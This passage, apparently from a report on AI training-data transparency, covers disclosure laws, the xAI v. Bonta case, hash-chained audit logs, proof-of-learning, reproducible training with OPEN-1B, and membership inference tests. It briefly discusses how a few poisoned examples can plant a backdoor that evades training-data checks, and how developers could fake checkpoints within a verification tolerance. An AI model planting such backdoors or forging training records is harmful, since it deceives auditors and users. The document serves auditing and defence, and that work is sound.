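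*The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) describes an "enforcement gap" between what companies must disclose and what anyone can verify. It finds the same gap in American nutrition labels, a common model for AI disclosure rules, and predicts a wider one for AI because the technology is harder to check.

### Why developers hold details back

Developers used to publish more about their training data. *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, an article in Tech Policy Press, attributes the decline to competition and fear of liability.

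The competitive argument against disclosure is that finding and choosing good data takes money and skill, and a competitor could copy the results for free. xAI's lawyers called AB 2013 a regime that "hands competitors a roadmap", according to Law360's *XAI Seeks To Block Calif. GenAI Training Data Disclosure Law*. The argument is most convincing for mixing weights, filters and little-known suppliers. It is much weaker for the use of Common Crawl, which every competitor already knows about. The EU template allows for this difference by requiring more detail about public data than private data and by leaving out the proportions.

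IBM's score suggests that a company can disclose a lot and stay in business. But IBM sells mainly to other companies, which may choose a model partly because they can see where its data came from. A developer of a consumer chatbot may not get that benefit. The four companies in the index that focus on business customers earned about five times as many points for resources as the others.

Security is a more limited concern. An attacker who knew which small websites a crawler visited could plant text there for the next model to learn. Details of a filter could also help someone evade it. Some companies made a similar argument to the Irish regulator, saying that explaining their fraud detection would help fraudsters. But an attacker can already guess that crawlers visit the largest websites, and the template does not ask for the internal details of filters. California exempts systems that serve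 only security purposes.

Legal exposure probably matters more. After Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement over pirated books, developers have an obvious reason not to publish a list of training data that copyright owners could use to sue. But the European Commission's notice lists helping rightsholders enforce their rights as a main purpose of the summary, so this exposure is intended. Developers have a fairer complaint where the law is unsettled, because a company that discloses lawful training may still have to pay to defend it. The Commission tells rightsholders to expect "detailed descriptions of both public and private datasets", but for licensed data the template asks only for the kinds of media.

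### xAI's challenge to California's law

xAI sued California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, on 29 December 2025, three days before AB 2013 took effect. It argued that the law takes its trade secrets without compensation, forces it to speak in violation of the First Amendment, and is too vague to follow. In the xAI motion for a preliminary injunction, the company asked the court to stop California from enforcing the law against it while the case continued.

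In March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block California's training data disclosure law. He wrote that xAI had shown a "distinct possibility" of winning, according to MLex's *xAI loses bid to block California training data disclosure law* (2026), but an injunction requires a likelihood. It is hard to prove that disclosure would destroy a trade secret without revealing something about the secret, and one problem with xAI's case was that it relied on what the judge's order called "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry (Bloomberg Law, *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law*, 2026).

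xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California. A central question there is how strictly the judges should test the law. xAI wants strict scrutiny, under which California would have to show that the law serves a compelling interest and goes no further than it needs to. California calls the summaries "classic commercial speech", as quoted in MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026), which would mean an easier test. The brief described in Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) also argues for a relaxed standard, on the grounds that the law gives users accurate information about a commercial product and does not seem to burden xAI's speech unduly. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026) supports California too, on behalf of the group and a coalition of 28 scholars and civil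 society groups.

Another group on California's side, the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project (2026), points out that xAI has already complied with the law without apparent harm to its business. But xAI's disclosure names only broad groups of sources, so it doesn't show what would happen if California demanded a detailed one. According to Popular AI, Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer at the hearing on 18 November 2026 where the state's power to demand information would end.

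The court had not ruled by 28 November. Its decision will settle only whether xAI gets temporary relief, and the district court has paused the rest of the case until then. Developers still have to publish their summaries. AB 2013 sets no penalties of its own, so California would probably have to enforce it through its general law against unfair competition.

### Whether lists of contents hide the decisions that matter

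Orr (2026), in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, doubts that much more detailed summaries would make developers accountable. A summary can list what is in a dataset, but people need to know why the developer included it before they can challenge that choice. Orr gives the example of web crawlers. Outsiders do not know how OpenAI's, Google's or Anthropic's crawlers find new pages or decide which to collect first. Research on crawlers suggests that these decisions can favour older, well-linked, English-language websites.

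The faulty label in the Taiwanese data fits this objection. A list of the training data for the first version of that model would have included a readmission label, but not the fact that the label left out days 1 to 14.

For other purposes, though, knowing what a dataset contains can be enough. Thiel found child sexual abuse material in LAION-5B by checking its images, without needing to know why LAION had chosen its sources. A patient who wants to know whether her records are in a training set would find a searchable list more useful than any explanation of the developer's policy.

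The large developers offer little evidence either way, because none of them has published a detailed list. But California law already requires developers to explain how their datasets serve the system's purpose and why they cleaned or modified the data. Orr describes the early disclosures under that law as broad and vague. If the law required more explanations of this kind, they would probably also be general unless it specified how detailed they had to be.

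Explanations are also easier to tidy up than lists. Orr observes that dataset documentation tends to turn a messy series of decisions into a neat story afterwards. In some cases there may have been no good reason to report, since the dataset creators he interviewed with Crawford often relied on shortcuts. Developers can generate a list of domains automatically from a crawler's logs, but an account of why engineers chose those domains a year ago depends on memory and on what the company wants people to believe. Dated design notes, filter tests and rejected versions of the dataset would give an auditor much better evidence of those decisions than any public summary is likely to contain.

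## How to check that a training record is true

Dated design notes are good evidence only if an auditor can tell that they weren't backdated. A developer could also fabricate detailed datasheets, logs and lists of sources for a training run that never took place. An auditor therefore has to check the record against something the developer can't change without being noticed, such as a copy held by someone else or the model's weights.

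The table lists the main tools for doing this.

| Tool | What a successful check proves | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Hash of the training file | The file is the same one the developer hashed earlier | Whether its contents are correct, and whether the model trained on it |
| Hash chain | Nobody has changed, removed or reordered log entries up to the last hash that an outsider holds | Whether the entries are true, and what nobody logged |
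| Digital signature | Someone with the signer's private key approved exactly this text | Whether the text is true |
| Bill of materials | What the developer says it used | Whether the list is correct and complete |
| Approximate repeat of some training | The repeated part roughly fits the declared data | Small changes, and any part nobody repeated |
| Exact repeat of a training step | The declared data and code turned one saved state into the next | Steps nobody repeated, and what the model learned |

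### Hashes and tamper-evident logs

SHA-256, a standard hash function, turns a file of any size into 64 characters. Changing one digit in one patient's row gives a completely different hash, and nobody is known to have found two different files with the same hash. Suppose the hospital hashes its 40,000 discharge records on the day it trains its readmission model and sends the hash to an outside auditor. A year later, the auditor can hash the file again and see whether it has changed. Until then, the hospital doesn't have to show anyone a patient's record.

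The hospital should hash the whole file. If it published a hash for each row, anyone could hash every likely combination of age band, length of stay and diagnosis group to see which ones matched.

Separate hashes do not protect a log, because someone could delete an entry along with its hash. A hash chain links the entries by calculating each hash from the entry and the hash before it:

*h*ₙ = SHA-256(entryₙ joined to *h*ₙ₋₁)

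*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* proposes recording a model's whole lifecycle in a log where each entry's hash depends on the one before it. If someone alters entry 40, its hash changes, and so does every later one. The paper says that an auditor can recalculate the chain to confirm that nobody has altered or shortened the log, but this works only if the auditor already has the latest hash from somewhere else. A hospital that keeps the only copy could change entry 40, recalculate all the later hashes and present a consistent chain. It could also drop the last ten entries, and the remaining chain would still be consistent. The paper mentions an optional remedy, which is to lodge hashes with an outside timestamping service.

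### What an audit trail would record in a hospital

The framework combines automatic and manual records. Software logs the dataset version, code version, test results and each deployment. Staff log approvals, exceptions to normal rules and formal statements, such as those about licensing, along with their reasons.

One of the framework's hypothetical cases is a health system whose doctors use a language model to draft visit notes. Some months later, its safety office notices delays in following up abnormal test results. With a complete log, the office could see which version of the model was running, when someone changed its prompt templates, and who approved its use beyond the first group of doctors. The supplier's part of the log would show which notes the supplier used for fine-tuning.

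A supplier may not want to share those entries. It could instead publish a signed reference to each one, with a hash and a few harmless details such as the model version. If a regulator or court later obtained the full entry, an auditor could check that the supplier had not rewritten it.

The framework's proposers acknowledge that the log gives the order of events but does not establish their causes. If the delays began a week after a template change, the safety office would have a lead to investigate. A more serious weakness is that the chain protects only the records someone adds to it. In the framework's demonstration software, a small addition to the training script records the run automatically, but registering a dataset takes a separate command, and hashing its contents is optional. If an engineer trained on an extra dataset without registering it, the chain would have no visible gap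 to reveal the omission.

### Bills of materials for models

A software bill of materials lists the components in a program so that users can check whether any of them has a known flaw. Apache Sourcelume applies the idea to training data. It became a top-level project in August 2026, according to the Apache Software Foundation's *The Apache® Software Foundation Announces New Top-Level Projects* (2026).

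*Tiny model, full provenance* (Nierbeck and Goodyear, 2026) describes two main records. The first gives a dataset's origin, chain of custody and licence. The model's developer publishes the second, which refers to the dataset records by permanent identifiers and gives each dataset's token count and share of the total. The developer also marks the disclosure as complete, partial or undisclosed.

This would give the hospital a much clearer answer about MIMIC-IV than the EU's template does. If a developer published a list marked complete and MIMIC-IV was not on it, the developer would be claiming that it had not used MIMIC-IV, and a leaked file or a court case could disprove that claim. If the list was marked partial, the hospital would know that MIMIC-IV might still have been used even though it was not listed.

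Nierbeck and Goodyear stress that Sourcelume doesn't determine whether anyone's claims are true. They tested the dataset record on Mímir, a corpus from the Danish Foundation Models project, by checking each dataset against the tables in the project's own report. This showed that the format could hold real information, but it did not test the report against the data.

Signatures can at least help users detect whether someone altered a list or a model on its way to them. C2PA's *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* extends the signed credentials used for photographs to datasets, software and models. A hospital that downloads an open-weight model could use such a credential to confirm that it has the developer's weights and not a modified copy.

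### Testing a record by repeating some of the training

To connect a record to the weights, someone has to redo at least part of the training. Jia and colleagues proposed a way to do this in 2021, called proof-of-learning. During training, the developer saves the weights at regular intervals, along with the settings and a list of which examples it used between saves. A verifier picks some of these intervals, usually the ones in which the weights changed most, and loads the weights from the start of each. The verifier then trains on the listed examples and compares the result *W*′ with the developer's next saved weights *W*. The interval passes if

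‖*W*′ − *W*‖ ≤ δ

where the left-hand side is the distance between the two sets of weights and δ is a tolerance. The tolerance has to be above zero because even an honest repeat on different hardware gives slightly different weights.

Suppose honest reruns of a training interval produce weights that differ by up to 0.04, so the verifier sets the tolerance δ at 0.05. If a developer secretly added examples that moved the weights by only 0.01, the interval would probably pass. A dishonest developer can also use this tolerance to build a false series of saved weights that passes even though the declared training never happened. The verifier also learns nothing about intervals it didn't check.

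Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud later proposed proof-of-training-data, which requires more of the developer. The developer commits to a transcript containing the data in order, the code, the settings and the saved weights. The developer also fixes the random seed, which determines the starting weights and the order of the data, before training begins, so that it can't try many seeds and keep whichever suits it.

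The verifier still retrains some intervals, but it also has a test that takes less computation. The test relies on the fact that models temporarily fit the examples they have just seen unusually well. If the developer says it used a certain batch of text between the tenth and eleventh saves, the eleventh set of weights should have a lower loss on that batch than on similar text the model has not reached yet. If the loss is not lower, the developer probably did not use the batch. This test works for large blocks of text but gives much weaker evidence about a handful of documents. Donaghy and colleagues make this weakness their main objection to both methods, because a few poisoned examples can be enough to plant a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that a particular phrase triggers.

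### Why ordinary training runs can't be repeated exactly

The tolerance is necessary because even an honest repeat of the training usually produces different weights. Computers round after almost every calculation, so the result of a sum depends on the order of the additions.

Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and has to add 1.00, 0.004 and 0.004. If it adds from left to right, it first gets 1.004, which it rounds to 1.00. The same happens when it adds the second 0.004, so the total is 1.00. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.008, and the total is 1.008, which it rounds to 1.01. Real chips keep more digits, but the order of addition can still change the total.

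Each training step adds up gradients from millions of tokens. A graphics processor (GPU) splits these sums among thousands of parallel lanes, and different types of GPU split them differently. Repeating the first step on a different type of GPU therefore gives slightly different weights. The second step starts from those weights, so the gap can grow. The hashes of the weights differ from the first step onward, so comparing them can't distinguish an honest repeat from fraud.

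PyTorch, the most widely used training software, has a setting that makes results repeatable on one machine. But Gensyn, the company behind OPEN-1B, notes in its documentation that two generations of Nvidia GPU, the A100 and H100, still give different outputs with this setting on. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) avoided these differences for small models by calculating at higher precision, rounding at set points in the calculation and recording close rounding decisions for the verifier to copy. With this method, training repeated exactly on three types of Nvidia GPU for models of up to 117 million parameters.

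### How OPEN-1B makes a step repeatable

Gensyn released OPEN-1B in September 2026 with its pretraining data, its training code and a tool that lets outsiders repeat any training step. Gensyn trained the 1.61-billion-parameter model on 400 billion tokens in 80,957 steps, which took 29.5 days on six machines with eight H100 GPUs each.

The RepOps software library makes every supported chip do arithmetic in the same way. It adds numbers in a fixed order and always rounds the result of a multiplication before adding to it, a rounding step that some chips would otherwise skip. Apple's GPUs treat extremely small numbers as zero, so RepOps makes the other chips do the same. It calculates each random number from the seed and a position, so the result does not depend on which GPU uses it.

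The data also has a fixed order. The seed, 42, and the list of data files determine a single stream of text, which the software cuts into windows of 4,097 tokens. The number of GPUs affects which GPU reads each window, but not which training step uses it.

To check a step, an auditor with one computer does the following:

1. Load the last published checkpoint before the step, which contains the weights and the optimiser's state (running averages of past gradients).
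2. Rebuild the same batch from the data stream. For most of the run, a batch has 288 small groups of windows, six for each of the 48 GPUs.
3. Calculate the gradient for each group in turn and add the gradients in the order the cluster used: within each GPU, then across the eight GPUs in a machine, then across the six machines.
4. Update the weights, then hash the data, gradients, weights and optimiser's state.
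5. Compare the result with the hash that Gensyn published for that step.

No tolerance is necessary, and a difference in the last bit of one weight changes the hash. Engineering problems interrupted Gensyn's training run, and each time it restarted from a checkpoint, the engineers compared the hashes of the repeated steps with the originals.

Exactly repeatable training is much slower than ordinary training. On six machines, Donaghy and colleagues measured 1.136 million tokens per second with ordinary PyTorch and 217,500 with their own software, which was about five times slower. That comparison leaves out hashing, which takes about six seconds per step and reduces the speed to 169,400 tokens per second, nearly seven times slower than PyTorch. The whole run would have taken about four days at PyTorch's speed.

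The model is also worse than it could have been. To save time, Gensyn did most of the calculations with 8-bit numbers, and by the end of training the loss was about 0.2 higher than in an ordinary 16-bit run on the same data. The cost also limited how much data Gensyn could use. OPEN-1B averaged 50.1 on a set of ten standard tests, compared with 61.5 for OLMo 2 1B, which trained on ten times as much text.

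### How many checks cover the whole run

Gensyn does not expect anyone to repeat the whole run alone. On one machine with eight H100s, its software processed 42,100 tokens per second, or about 5,300 per GPU. At that speed, an auditor with one H100 would need about 15 minutes to repeat a typical training step and 2.4 years to repeat them all. An ordinary desktop computer would take much longer.

Gensyn wants many auditors to check different steps. It published a checkpoint only every 100 steps, so an auditor who wants to check step 4,250 has to start from step 4,200 and repeat 50 steps. It makes more sense for each auditor to check a whole stretch between checkpoints. The run has 810 of these stretches, so 810 independent checks would cover it, each taking about a day on one H100. If volunteers picked stretches at random, it would take about 5,900 checks on average to cover them all.

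Fewer checks are enough to catch widespread cheating. If 5% of the stretches contained a false step, checking 60 stretches at random would find at least one false step about 95% of the time. But a dishonest developer needs only one false step, since it could swap in different weights there and train honestly before and after. To have a 95% chance of catching that step, auditors would have to check 770 of the 810 stretches. The certainty that Gensyn advertises therefore requires checking every stretch.

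The check also depends on the auditors. If an auditor reports a match without running anything, the report looks the same as one from a completed check, so each stretch of training needs at least two independent auditors. Disagreements take little computation to settle, because anyone can repeat the disputed step. Gensyn's *Verde* describes a method that narrows a dispute to the first operation on which two parties disagree, so a referee has to recalculate only that operation. The method requires at least one party to be honest.

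### Testing Gensyn's claims

Proof that a model was trained as declared would come from outsiders repeating the training steps. A hash alone isn't enough, since anyone can publish one. Donaghy and colleagues write that their run ends in a single hash that "definitively proves" they trained the model exactly as declared, but no independent audit seems to have appeared by early December 2026.

Outsiders also have to rely on RepOps, which the paper calls "proprietary" even though Gensyn has released the training code. If the library contained a mistake or a hidden instruction, it would affect both the original run and the repeat, so the hashes would still match. Repeating the run with an independently written library that followed the same rounding rules would be a much stronger test. The paper explains many of these rules, so someone could attempt to write one.

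Gensyn has a commercial reason to promote this kind of checking, because it runs a network for machine-learning work on other people's computers, where users need to know that strangers did the calculations correctly. Anyone can test the method, so trusting it depends less on Gensyn's motives than trusting most methods would. But Gensyn's commercial interest is a good reason to wait for audits by people outside the company.

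A complete audit would cover training only from the finished dataset onward. Gensyn built that dataset from four public collections, mainly of web pages, and relied on their creators' filters. If one of those collections had dropped the licence information from the hospital's pneumonia leaflet, an auditor could show exactly when the model trained on the leaflet but would still not know its licence terms. The audit also would not explain decisions made before the final run. Gensyn changed the model's design after finding that gradients gradually increased in an earlier attempt, and an auditor could not tell from the final run's hashes what else Gensyn had tried. A log of decisions, like the one in the audit-trail framework, would help explain those earlier choices.

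The paper's boldest claim is that an auditor can be "absolutely certain which biases may be present". An auditor can be certain which documents the model trained on, but there are up to 332 million of them, and reading them all would not show what the model had learned. Researchers on the pneumonia project had every training record and still needed a readable model to find the asthma fault. The published data could also contain a backdoor, and repeating the training exactly would reproduce it.

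### Fully open models as evidence

Most releases described as open do not include enough material to repeat the training even approximately. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found that none of sixteen notable open releases included the data recipe that the Open Source Initiative's definition asks for. Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, treats Nvidia's Nemotron models as an intermediate case because Nvidia releases much of their data but not all of it. An auditor could not repeat any step that used the missing data.

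OLMo, Apertus and Marin come with their data and training code. Donaghy and colleagues correctly point out that following these recipes exactly would still give slightly different weights, so nobody can confirm the published ones bit for bit. But they understate how much an auditor can do with such a release. If the developer has also published checkpoints and the order of the data, an auditor can retrain from one checkpoint to the next and see whether the weights end up close, which is essentially proof-of-learning. Both are available for the SwaFlow models. This kind of retraining would probably reveal that a developer had secretly replaced a whole source, but it could easily miss a few added documents.

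Many useful checks don't require any retraining, as Thiel's search of LAION-5B showed. Ai2's *Olmo 3* offers "full traceability back to training data". A hospital could search such a corpus for its leaflet without reproducing the model's weights bit for bit, but it would have to trust that the developer had published the real corpus.

Marin's developers also work in public, which gives outsiders some evidence of why they made their choices. *Post-Training in the Open* (Feuer, 2026) says that everything needed to reproduce Marin's Snowball model, which was trained on 10 trillion tokens, is on GitHub and the chat service Discord. Other companies run those sites and date each post, so the developers would find it harder to invent a history afterwards than if they kept their notes on their own server.

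Some fully open releases are much larger than OPEN-1B. *K2-Horizon* (Xing, 2026) describes six models, the largest with 375 billion parameters, released with their data, logs, code and checkpoints from every stage of training. Four of them share a corpus of 22 trillion tokens. The release also includes the software that produced roughly 10 trillion tokens of synthetic text, so outsiders can see how the developers made it.

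An auditor should check that promised files have been released. When the largest K2 Horizon model launched, its Hugging Face page, *K2 Horizon 375B A23B FP8*, offered only the final weights and stated that the data, training code and earlier checkpoints "will be released". For a while, users of this model from a fully open project could examine no more than users of any other open-weight model.

For now, an auditor has to choose between a small model whose training can be repeated exactly and much more capable models whose records can be tested only approximately. The developer of a hosted model could let auditors repeat training steps in a secure room without publishing its data. But the developer would have to plan for this before training, and few companies are likely to accept a run that takes five to seven times as long.

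### Would the hospital's own training run pass?

A small local model is far easier to check. If the hospital trained a logistic regression on its 40,000 records, an auditor could check the entire run in minutes by repeating it.

The auditor would not need a special library either. Training a logistic regression to completion normally gives one best set of weights, whatever the order of the data, and two computers should agree on them to many decimal places. Suppose 8,000 of the 40,000 patients came back, and someone secretly deleted one of their records. In a model with only a baseline, the log-odds would fall by about 0.0001. That change would make no difference to any patient, but it is far larger than the rounding error, so the auditor could detect a single missing record.

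A random forest like the Taiwanese model takes a little more care to check, because the software picks records and inputs at random for each tree. If the hospital did not save the random seed, the auditor would get a different forest with similar accuracy when retraining, and could not confirm that the original came from the declared data.

The hospital would fail the check if it had kept only the finished model and the database query, because its records keep changing and the same query a year later gives a different file. To pass, it has to keep the exact training file, the code, the software versions, the seed and the weights, and give an outsider a hash of them all on the day of training. This costs almost nothing for a small model, and any hospital could start with its next model.

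NYU Langone would find it much harder to check Lang1's training record, because nobody could repeat the training exactly unless the developers had used something like RepOps from the start. If this slowed training as much as it did for OPEN-1B, the cost of the one-billion-parameter version would rise from $180,000 to roughly $900,000 to $1.2 million. Auditors would also need permission to use the clinical notes, so the hospital could not invite hundreds of volunteers to share the work.

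If the Taiwanese model's developers had hashed and logged their first version, an auditor could have reproduced it exactly, including the faulty label, and the match would not have exposed the error.

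## Testing from outside whether a text was used in training

Customers of hosted models rarely get a training record to check. If the hospital wants to know whether a developer trained on its pneumonia leaflet or on MIMIC-IV, it has to look for evidence in the model's behaviour.

Membership inference means testing from a model's outputs whether a given text was in its training data. The text can be a single passage, a document or a whole collection. For a document, the tester combines evidence from many passages, since the model may have learned only a few of them well. Researchers call the test "dataset inference" when it covers a whole collection, such as MIMIC-IV. Dataset inference can show that a developer used the collection without identifying which documents the developer used.

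### The trace that training leaves

Like proof-of-training-data, membership inference relies on a model having a slightly lower loss on text it has trained on than on similar text it has not. Perplexity measures how well the model predicts a passage:

perplexity = exp[−(1/*L*) Σ ln *p*ₜ]

Here *L* is the number of tokens and *p*ₜ is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Suppose a model gives five tokens of a discharge note the probabilities 0.9, 0.8, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.01, where the last token is a nurse's surname. The perplexity is 4.25. If training on the note had raised the surname's probability to 0.1, the perplexity would be 2.68.

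Most models can predict "the patient was" without having seen the note, so another measure, Min-K%, ignores the easy tokens:

Min-K% = average of ln *p*ₜ over the K% of tokens with the lowest probabilities

With K set to 40, only the last two tokens count toward the score, which rises from −3.11 to −1.96 when the model has learned the surname. A higher score is stronger evidence that the model was trained on the note.

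Real traces are much fainter than this. Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, measured them by repeating the last 50 billion tokens of training for OLMo 2 1B, a small fully open model. They assembled 7,814 pairs of similar documents and randomly chose one from each pair to insert into the training data. They compared their model with the released one, which had trained on the same data in the same order apart from the insertions.

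For documents that were new to the model and inserted once, training raised the average log-probability per token by 0.022, which lowers perplexity by about 2%. The inserted document gained more than its partner in 85% of pairs, so the effect is real, but it is too small and variable to settle most cases about one document. With the threshold set to wrongly flag 1% of the unused documents, the main test flagged 3.8% of the used ones, and a refined version flagged 8.8%. Both versions relied on the nearly identical model trained without the documents, which no outsider would have. Without a second model, no method flagged more than 1.6% of the used documents.

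Repetition makes a text much easier to detect. When Banaei and colleagues inserted papers eight times, the test caught 79% of them, although that figure is based on only about 100 pairs.

### How a good test can produce mostly false accusations

Suppose a publisher tests 1,000 documents, and the developer trained on 50 of them. The test correctly flags 60% of those 50 and wrongly flags 5% of the other 950. The publisher then has 30 correct flags and about 48 false ones, and can't tell which are which.

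If the developer had trained on 500 of the documents, the same test would give 300 correct accusations and 25 false ones. The list's reliability therefore depends on how many documents the developer used, which is what the publisher is trying to find out. With only 50 used documents, as in the first example, the 3.8% test would do even worse, finding about two of them and wrongly flagging nine or ten others.

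### From passages to a list of suspect documents

Niu, Ge and Huang (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Training Data Auditing of Large Language Models*, propose a way to limit the share of false accusations. It has six steps:

1. Split each document into passages, which they call chunks. Calculate perplexity, Min-K% and similar measures for each chunk, and combine them into one score. The weights for combining them come from documents that the tester already knows to be used or unused.
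2. Compare each chunk with chunks from documents known to be unused. Its p-value is (1 + the number of unused chunks that score at least as high) ÷ (1 + the number of unused chunks).
3. Combine the chunks into a document score by averaging cot(π*p*) over their p-values.
4. Compare that score with the scores of a separate set of unused documents, which gives a p-value for the document in the same way.
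5. Test the whole collection by comparing its document scores with those of the unused set. Shuffling documents between the two groups many times shows how often chance alone produces as large a difference.
6. Draw up a list of suspect documents from their p-values.

The formula in step 3 lets one revealing passage raise a document's score substantially, even if the other passages look ordinary. It converts a p-value of 0.5 to 0 and a p-value of 0.001 to about 318, then averages the results across chunks. A document with seven chunks at 0.5 and one at 0.001 therefore scores about 40, while a document with eight mildly suspicious chunks, each at 0.1, scores only about 3.

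Step 6 uses the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, a standard method for making many tests at once. The tester sorts the *m* documents by p-value and chooses a tolerable share of false entries, *q*. The list then runs down to the largest rank *r* at which

*r*th smallest p-value ≤ *r* × *q* ÷ *m*

For the publisher's 1,000 documents and a tolerance of 10%, a list of 30 is possible only if the 30th smallest p-value is at most 0.003. Step 4 needs at least 333 unused documents to produce a p-value that low. Niu and colleagues prove that, averaged over repeated audits, no more than 10% of the entries will be false.

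They tested the framework on scientific papers from arXiv, an online archive, and on medical questions and answers from the website HealthCareMagic:

| | arXiv papers | Medical records |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Pythia-6.9B, pretrained on the papers | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, fine-tuned on the records |
| AUROC for one document | 0.755 | 0.970 |
| Used documents caught, with 1% of unused ones wrongly flagged | 15.6% | 53.5% |
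| Used documents caught, with 5% wrongly flagged | 23.0% | 82.1% |
| Collections detected when half the documents were used | About 75% with 30 papers, 100% with 100 | 100% |
| Used documents that reached the list when half were used | Under 10% | About 75% |

The share of false entries stayed below 10% in these tests, but keeping it that low made the list for arXiv short. Even when the model had trained on every paper in a collection, the list included only 11% to 13% of them. A publisher could therefore show that a developer had probably used its journals but could name few of the articles.

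The medical records were probably easier to detect because the model was trained on them twice during fine-tuning, and because the tester could compare the fine-tuned model with the original Llama. So if a hospital fine-tuned an open-weight model on its patients' notes and published the model, someone who already had a copy of a note could often tell that the hospital had trained on it.

Niu and colleagues also studied 165 books, treating the 105 published by 2021 as used in training and the 60 published in 2023 as unused. A test that separates these two groups may only be separating older books from newer ones.

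### When date or style passes for membership

A test's false-accusation rate is how often it would flag a text if the model had not trained on that text. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained* that outsiders can't measure this rate for a large commercial model. They would have to retrain the model without the text, but they lack the rest of the training data and the money. Outsiders instead compare the text with others that they believe the developer did not use, and any other difference between them can be mistaken for a sign that the text was used in training.

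In many early evaluations, the texts used in training differed from the unused ones in other ways, such as date. The benchmark WikiMIA, for example, took its used texts from Wikipedia before 2017 and its unused ones from after 2023. A classifier can separate such groups by the events they mention, without access to the model. *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (2024) found that classifiers of this kind outperformed the published tests. Small differences in how researchers collected the two groups could also reveal which texts were used. *FiMMIA* (2025) found severe differences between the groups in most of the more recent benchmarks it examined.

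*OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) matched used and unused texts on vocabulary and, where possible, on date and quality. A classifier that counted words without consulting the model then did no better than guessing. The best of 18 membership tests had an average AUROC of only 0.68. Removing the matching raised some scores and lowered others, by as much as 0.42. On web pages about mathematics, it raised the score for perplexity by 0.29 and lowered the score for a closely related measure by 0.31. A tester therefore can't correct for mismatched texts by subtracting a fixed amount from the score.

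The texts being compared should also match in subject, because a model gets better at predicting the kinds of text it trains on. After Banaei and colleagues added many arXiv papers to the training data, the model also improved on arXiv papers it had never seen. This improvement was larger than the extra gain from training on a particular paper. They then compared 13 unseen papers with question-and-answer posts from Stack Exchange, and the test wrongly identified the papers as training data more than 99.9% of the time. Testing more papers would not have helped, because the model had improved on arXiv papers in general.

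In *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026) ran three dataset-level methods on models from several families and got the right answer in 201 of 335 tests. One method wrongly reported that OLMo 2 had trained on the training questions of two benchmarks, MMLU and DROP. It compared them with the same benchmarks' test questions, which may differ in difficulty or style even though they seem like a natural match. On specialised medical models, the same method missed the MedQA exam questions that all of them had trained on.

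The guarantee that Niu and colleagues prove also depends on comparable texts. If the real scores depart from the ideal case by δ, the permitted error rises by at most δ. With a δ of 0.2, a 10% limit becomes a 30% limit. But a tester who doesn't know the training data can't measure δ directly. When Niu and colleagues filled the comparison set with unusually long medical answers, the share of false entries rose above 10% in collections where few records had been used in training.

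### Holding texts back for comparison

One solution is for writers to set comparison texts aside before publication. *LLM Dataset Inference* (2024) suggests that a writer could take a dispute to a trusted arbiter, who would get access to the model's token probabilities and compare the published work with the texts set aside.

Unpublished drafts make poor comparison texts because the final version is usually more polished. Zhang and colleagues also point out that publishing a text changes what appears elsewhere on the internet. If J.K. Rowling had picked her hero's name at random and could equally well have called him Leo Osborne, a model trained on Wikipedia and fan sites, but on none of the novels, would still assign "Harry Potter" a much higher probability than "Leo Osborne".

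The hospital could avoid the first problem by writing leaflets in matched pairs and flipping a coin to decide which of each pair to publish. In Banaei and colleagues' experiment, 13 pairs were enough to detect training 80% of the time, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. That result again relied on the nearly identical model. When they used an earlier public version of OLMo instead, they needed 87 pairs. The hospital would probably need even more for a hosted model with no public earlier version.

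Organisations that have already published all their texts could generate the comparison texts. *Unlocking Post-hoc Dataset Inference with Synthetic Data* (2025) trains a small model to imitate the suspect texts, then corrects for the differences a classifier can detect between the imitations and the originals. The method needs a lot of text. Zarzecki and colleagues got 12 of 32 answers right with it when they trained the small model on 2,000 documents, and 23 of 32 when they trained it on nearly all of the available data.

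MIMIC-IV's curators are better placed than most to give an arbiter a fair comparison for future releases, because they could hold back a random sample of notes from the same hospital. Notes from another hospital would be a worse comparison because they would differ in style, abbreviations and patients.

### Planting a marker before publication

A random marker removes the need to find comparable texts. Suppose the hospital picks a nine-digit code at random and hides it in its leaflet. Later, it asks how well the model predicts that code compared with 999 other random codes. If the model never encountered the code, each of the 1,000 is equally likely to come first, so the real one will do so only once in 1,000 tries. In general, Zhang and colleagues show that the chance of a false accusation is at most

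*k* ÷ *N*

when the tester accepts any of the top *k* places among *N* codes. The code must be meaningless, so that nobody quotes or discusses it. The formula limits false accusations but not missed cases. A developer's software might delete the code while cleaning the page, and a code that the model saw only once may leave too faint a trace.

Huang, Chaudhuri and Wang (2026), in *Dataset Watermarking with Provable Black-Box Detection*, developed a marker that testers can detect from a model's written replies alone. They picked 250 pairs of ordinary words at random and had a language model edit a dataset so that the two words in each pair appeared together more often. They collected 20,000 replies from each suspect model and checked whether those pairs were more common in the replies than other pairs. Because the pairs are random and secret, the test's limit on false accusations holds for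 any model.

The test detected the marker in 58 of 60 runs at the 5% significance level. Each run involved fine-tuning an open-weight model with three passes over 1,000 marked examples, so the result is weak evidence about pretraining, where a developer might use the examples once among trillions of tokens. The test also suits datasets much better than leaflets, which are too short to hold hundreds of word pairs.

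Researchers disagree about the false-positive rate of an earlier marker that relies on rewording a dataset and measuring perplexity. *STAMP Your Content* (2025) tested it in a pretraining run of 6.7 billion tokens that included each marked test set once, and found no false positives. Huang and colleagues report that its false-positive rate can exceed the stated level on models that were not trained on the data. Their own method competes with this marker, but their proof gives their method the stronger guarantee.

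No marker helps with texts that a developer collected before anyone marked them. Markers therefore cannot be used to test for training on MIMIC-IV or most published books, except for new editions.

### Getting a model to repeat a text

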